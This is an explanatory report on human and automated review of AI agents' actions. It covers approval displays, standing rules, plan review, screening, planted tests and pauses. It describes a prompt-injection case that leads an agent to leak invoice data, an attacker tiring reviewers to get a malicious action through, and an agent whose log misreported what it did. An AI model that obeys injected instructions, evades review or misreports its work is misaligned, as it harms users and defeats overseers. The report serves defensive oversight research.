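Sometimes even the complete command doesn't show whether an action is safe. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. The action is harmful only because of how the agent made the file.

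Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better prompt helps people catch such cases. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each shown a different display. Each person made 12 decisions, six about harmful proposals and six about harmless ones, for 960 in total.

The bare prompt briefly described the action. The second display added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restrictions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order. The fourth used the same facts, but it quoted the user's restriction, highlighted the relevant earlier steps, and stated their combined consequence just above the buttons. For the invoices, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and would now send it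 to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rules.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the approval rates, pooled across participants.

| Display | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
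| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.8 | 0.2 |

With the bare prompt, people caught 45.0% of harmful proposals and refused 8.3% of harmless ones (z = −0.13 and −1.38), so d′ is about 1.3. With the summary, they caught 75.8% and refused 14.2% (z = 0.70 and −1.07), so d′ is about 1.8.

People with the summary therefore told harmful proposals from harmless ones better, but they also refused more readily. Better sensitivity alone would have raised the catch rate from 45% to about 55%. The other 21 percentage points came from their lower criterion for refusing. This helped in the experiment, where half of the proposals were harmful, but where few are, it would lead people to refuse many harmless proposals while catching few additional harmful ones.

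Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposals are harmful and people keep the same catch and false refusal rates. They would catch between four and five of the harmful proposals with the bare prompt and between seven and eight with the summary, but the summary would also increase the number of harmless proposals they refuse from about 83 to about 140. In practice, people would probably become less willing to refuse once they saw how rare harm was, and would then miss more harmful proposals.

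Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The advantage of the summary over the log is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people with the summary approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful proposals, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster, but the interval for that difference nearly reaches zero. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

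### The price of reading more

At the median times, someone who answers 200 prompts a day would spend about 54 minutes on them with the bare prompt, 129 minutes with the log and 111 minutes with the summary. Participants rated their workload at 43 on average with the summary, compared with 27 with the bare prompt.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the stakes. At the earlier rate of 50 cents for 30 seconds, the additional 17 seconds cost about 28 cents per prompt, and the catch rate rises by 31 points. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the summary pays for itself when an average harmful action would cost more than about $900, not counting the cost of the extra needless refusals. The extra time is easy to justify for changes to a live database, but not for edits the user can undo.

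### When the summary is wrong

The summaries in the experiment were always correct, but in everyday use software has to work out the consequences. Hossain and colleagues tested their own software separately. The software records what the agent does and which files it derives from which, without relying on the agent's account. It identified 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless cases. It found 95% of violations visible in a single action and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. When its records had gaps, it found only 64% of the latter.

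Suppose reviewers catch 75.8% of harmful proposals when the summary reveals the problem, and the summary reveals it in 89.2% of cases. If they trust the summary in the remaining cases and catch nothing, their overall catch rate is about 68%. If they do as well in those cases as people with a bare prompt, it is about 72%. Both figures are well above the bare prompt's 45%, so an imperfect summary can still be worth having. But nobody has tested how reviewers react to wrong summaries in this system, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident error could itself cause automation bias.

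The summary also did not help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such proposals with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. The numbers are too small to be sure, and people with the log already approved a smaller share of these proposals than of harmful ones in general, so the summary had less room to help.

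Another danger, shown in experiments on reviewing agents' finished work, is that a display can make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, the agent added two items to a shopping cart but recorded three in its log, and one participant who read the log believed it.

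The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that participants readily noticed failures visible in the agent's output but often missed defects that the output did not show, while remaining confident. A good display therefore needs to make evidence of harm easier to find as well as making the agent's work easier to read.

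### Whether explanations make up for a shorter deadline

Hossain and colleagues' participants had no time limit. Under a deadline, more information may not be enough. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, seeing more of the aid's reasoning made people's decisions more accurate overall, but it did not make up for having 12 seconds instead of 25. Reading an explanation takes time, so a hurried person may not be able to use it fully.

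In Tatasciore and Loft's *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), transparency helped participants mainly by leading them to accept more correct advice, and less by leading them to reject more wrong advice. That is useful when people are too sceptical of a good aid, but at an approval prompt, where people already accept nearly everything, it would mostly make them approve more harmless actions.

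The later experiment also tested whether an aid should show its confidence in each recommendation, and 67 of the 131 participants saw this information. When the aid was less confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and took longer to decide. Showing the aid's confidence made no difference to overall accuracy. Labelling an agent's proposals "low confidence" may therefore lead reviewers to reject more of them without helping them tell which are harmful.

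### Fewer prompts through standing rules

Asking reviewers fewer questions also saves them time, and in theory it should leave them more attention for each one. The full version of Yan's experiment tested this by comparing three ways of controlling an agent, with 113 people in total.

As described earlier, one group answered requests for all 18 actions, and another answered only the ten that an AI model passed on. Both sets of requests included the seven actions that went beyond the assigned tasks. The third group set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

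| Arrangement | People | Average prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when prompted | Average time, including setting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| AI model screens actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excess than approving every action did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from AI screening was 14.5 points, but was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

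The rules had so little effect because people seldom used them to decide in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent is about to act, and people then usually said yes. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two excess actions and no necessary ones, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

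When AI screened the requests, people saw fewer prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with eight seconds for people who answered every request, but they did not review them any better. They may have taken longer because the remaining requests were harder to judge.

It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so much more when asked. The most cautious people may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But this cannot explain why the group blocked less overall, since the blocked total includes everything "never" stopped. People may have felt their rules had already dealt with the danger, though Yan's experiment cannot show this.

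Yan initially assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group only. The result holds without them. Among the 94 people originally recruited, the gap between standing rules and approving every action was 25 points, although only 16 of them had standing rules.

### When the user welcomes the extra action

Counting every approved excess action as a failure may be unfair to Yan's participants. The clearest example is the unrequested call to the airport, which was useful and did no obvious harm. All 31 people with standing rules who received a prompt about it approved it, as did nearly everyone in the group that answered every request.

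People who understand such a request and agree to it are extending the task, but agreeing without reading it is an error, even if the result happens to please them. Both cases are recorded as approvals, so the record cannot be used to tell them apart. Salerno and colleagues found that the software practitioners they interviewed cared about whether an action matched what they wanted as well as whether the agent was allowed to take it, and recommend that permission systems keep these two questions separate.

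This objection weakens Yan's results as a measure of how many harmful actions people miss, but it weakens the comparison between designs less. Excluding the airport call, people with standing rules still approved 61% of the excess actions they were asked about, compared with 32% for people who were asked to approve every action. Random assignment should have given the groups similar tastes, at least before the extra recruitment, so one group probably didn't just welcome twice as many of the same actions.

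A prompt could help by quoting the original request beside the proposed action, as Hossain and colleagues' summary did. Reviewers would then at least know they were being asked for something new, though they would still have to decide whether they wanted it.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

Reviewing one plan can replace dozens of approval prompts, and people may find it easier to judge an agent's overall intentions than a series of commands. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, though this does not show that they catch more harm.

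*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before the agent started, some could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, and others could do both or neither. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed.

People were poor at recognising the flawed plans. Their trust matched the plan's quality in 75% to 97% of cases when the original plan was sound, but in only 3% to 27% when it was flawed. Editing made the sound plans slightly worse on average. It improved one flawed plan, which had combined two payments into one step so that the agent made only one of them. Only 10% to 13% of people who could edit that plan got a correct final result, but nobody got one without editing.

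A person who approves only the plan cannot catch mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. In another task, the agent had a sound plan for choosing a travel itinerary but often picked the wrong itinerary. About 5% of participants got the right result when the agent acted by itself, compared with 22% or 23% when they could correct its actions.

Plan approval therefore suits tasks where the main risk is that the agent has misunderstood the goal. It takes a few minutes of concentrated reading at the start, and participants in He and colleagues' experiment who edited plans reported more mental effort and frustration. Plan approval fails when the plan is plausible but wrong, or when the agent departs from the plan. Software can reduce the risk of departures by requiring fresh approval for any action outside the plan, but this brings back some of the prompts that plan approval removes.

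### Passing on only the doubtful actions

Automatic screening saves more time, because people see only the actions that software can't confidently allow or block. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, and a screening tool sends a reviewer eight of these and 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then sees about 58 proposals, 14% of them harmful. If the reviewer used Hossain and colleagues' summary and had the same catch rate as their participants, they would catch about six of the harmful ones in 32 minutes. Someone who reviewed all 1,000 with a bare prompt would catch between four and five and take four and a half hours.

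Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending a reviewer too many actions can make an agent less safe. In a simulation with 125 mostly difficult actions, the reviewer judged perfectly up to a fixed capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each additional review. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the software sent 64% of actions for review.

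Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer out. If the software passed 88% of the harmless actions on to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the results show how overload could defeat review, but not how many prompts a real person can handle.

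The greatest risk of screening is that nobody looks at what the tool wrongly allows. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught 89% of the obviously dangerous commands that testers mostly approved. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer missed 7% of the synthetic attacks created by the AI safety company Apollo Research, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it. But in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the reviewer blocked the command that caused the harm in only 3.9% of a set of dangerous file tasks, and four other automatic approvers blocked it in between 0% and 14.7%.

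The approvers blocked the harmless counterparts of these tasks about as often, so their d′ was close to zero. One approver, TS-Guard, blocked at least one command in 87% of the tasks, but blocked the harmful command in only 9%. Counting blocked actions would therefore have made it look far more effective than it was. Screening tools, like people, evidently recognise some kinds of harm much more easily than others.

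When neither a person nor a tool can see in advance that a file change is dangerous, making the change reversible may work better than adding another check. *Shall We Approve?* also tested YoloFS, a file system with no approver, in which the agent could undo its changes. Of 102 dangerous runs, 3 of the 66 in which the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. Undoing helps only if someone or something notices the damage, and it cannot recall a sent message.

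*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar division of work. Automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact. The framework also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. This division depends on the software sorting actions correctly and on reviewers having enough time for the difficult ones. Employers will lose the benefit if they assign more agents to each reviewer because there are fewer prompts.

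### Planted test cases

Airport screening software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. An organisation could do the same with approval prompts by occasionally showing a harmful command that will not run even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's experiment used this method once with each paid tester.

Planted cases solve the measurement problem described earlier, because the organisation knows which proposals are harmful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests also including old cases that experts have already judged with plenty of time. The organisation can compare the experts' answers with what reviewers decide under their normal workload. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends planting errors to test directly whether a reviewer's judgement has deteriorated.

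Measuring one reviewer's catch rate precisely takes a long time. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted cases has an observed catch rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. At 200 prompts a day and one planted case per 100 prompts, collecting 100 cases would take ten working weeks. Results for a whole team would come sooner.

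Planted flaws also need to test the whole system, not only the prompts that people see. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agent activity at these companies reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper proposes planting flaws throughout agents' work and measuring the share that neither automated monitors nor people identify. For example, if monitors send 80 of 100 planted flaws to reviewers, who recognise 60 of them, the reviewers' catch rate is 75% but the system's is 60%.

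There is a strong case for using planted commands to measure how well people review, but the case for using them as training is less certain and rests mostly on other tasks. They could improve reviewing because they make harmful-looking proposals more common and give reviewers feedback they normally lack. In visual search, short periods of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but also false alarms. Yan's participants did not catch a larger share of excess actions when those actions were more common, though they received no feedback.

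Reviewing two planted cases a day takes only about a minute. However, reviewers may learn to recognise the plants and relax when a prompt doesn't look like one. They may also dismiss a real attack as a test. If the plants are more obvious than real harmful commands, the organisation will overestimate how safe it is.

### Enforced pauses

A system can also make people wait before they answer. If a reviewer can't press yes for ten seconds, reading the command during that time takes effort but no extra time. This should encourage checking when haste is the only obstacle. It won't help someone who can't understand the command or who looks at another window until the button becomes active.

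Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) on "cognitive forcing", which includes making people wait for an AI's explanation. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on correct advice. People performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. Forcing may have made people less willing to accept any advice (their criterion) more than it improved their ability to tell correct advice from wrong (their sensitivity). The evidence from visual search is also discouraging, because making people answer more slowly did not help them find rare targets.

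A ten-second pause on each of 200 prompts a day would take 33 minutes, and some users would respond by switching the prompts off. Limiting the pause to irreversible actions would cut this to 40 seconds if they make up one prompt in 50. People may also be more likely to notice the pause if it is rare.

A pause after the answer could help reviewers catch a different kind of error. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct an answer they had just given. If the system waited a few seconds before running an approved command, reviewers would have the same chance. This would help them catch slips, but not problems in commands they had never read.

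Yan suggests a different kind of countdown, in which a reversible action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. The user wouldn't have to answer, but the system would count silence as consent, with the risks already described.
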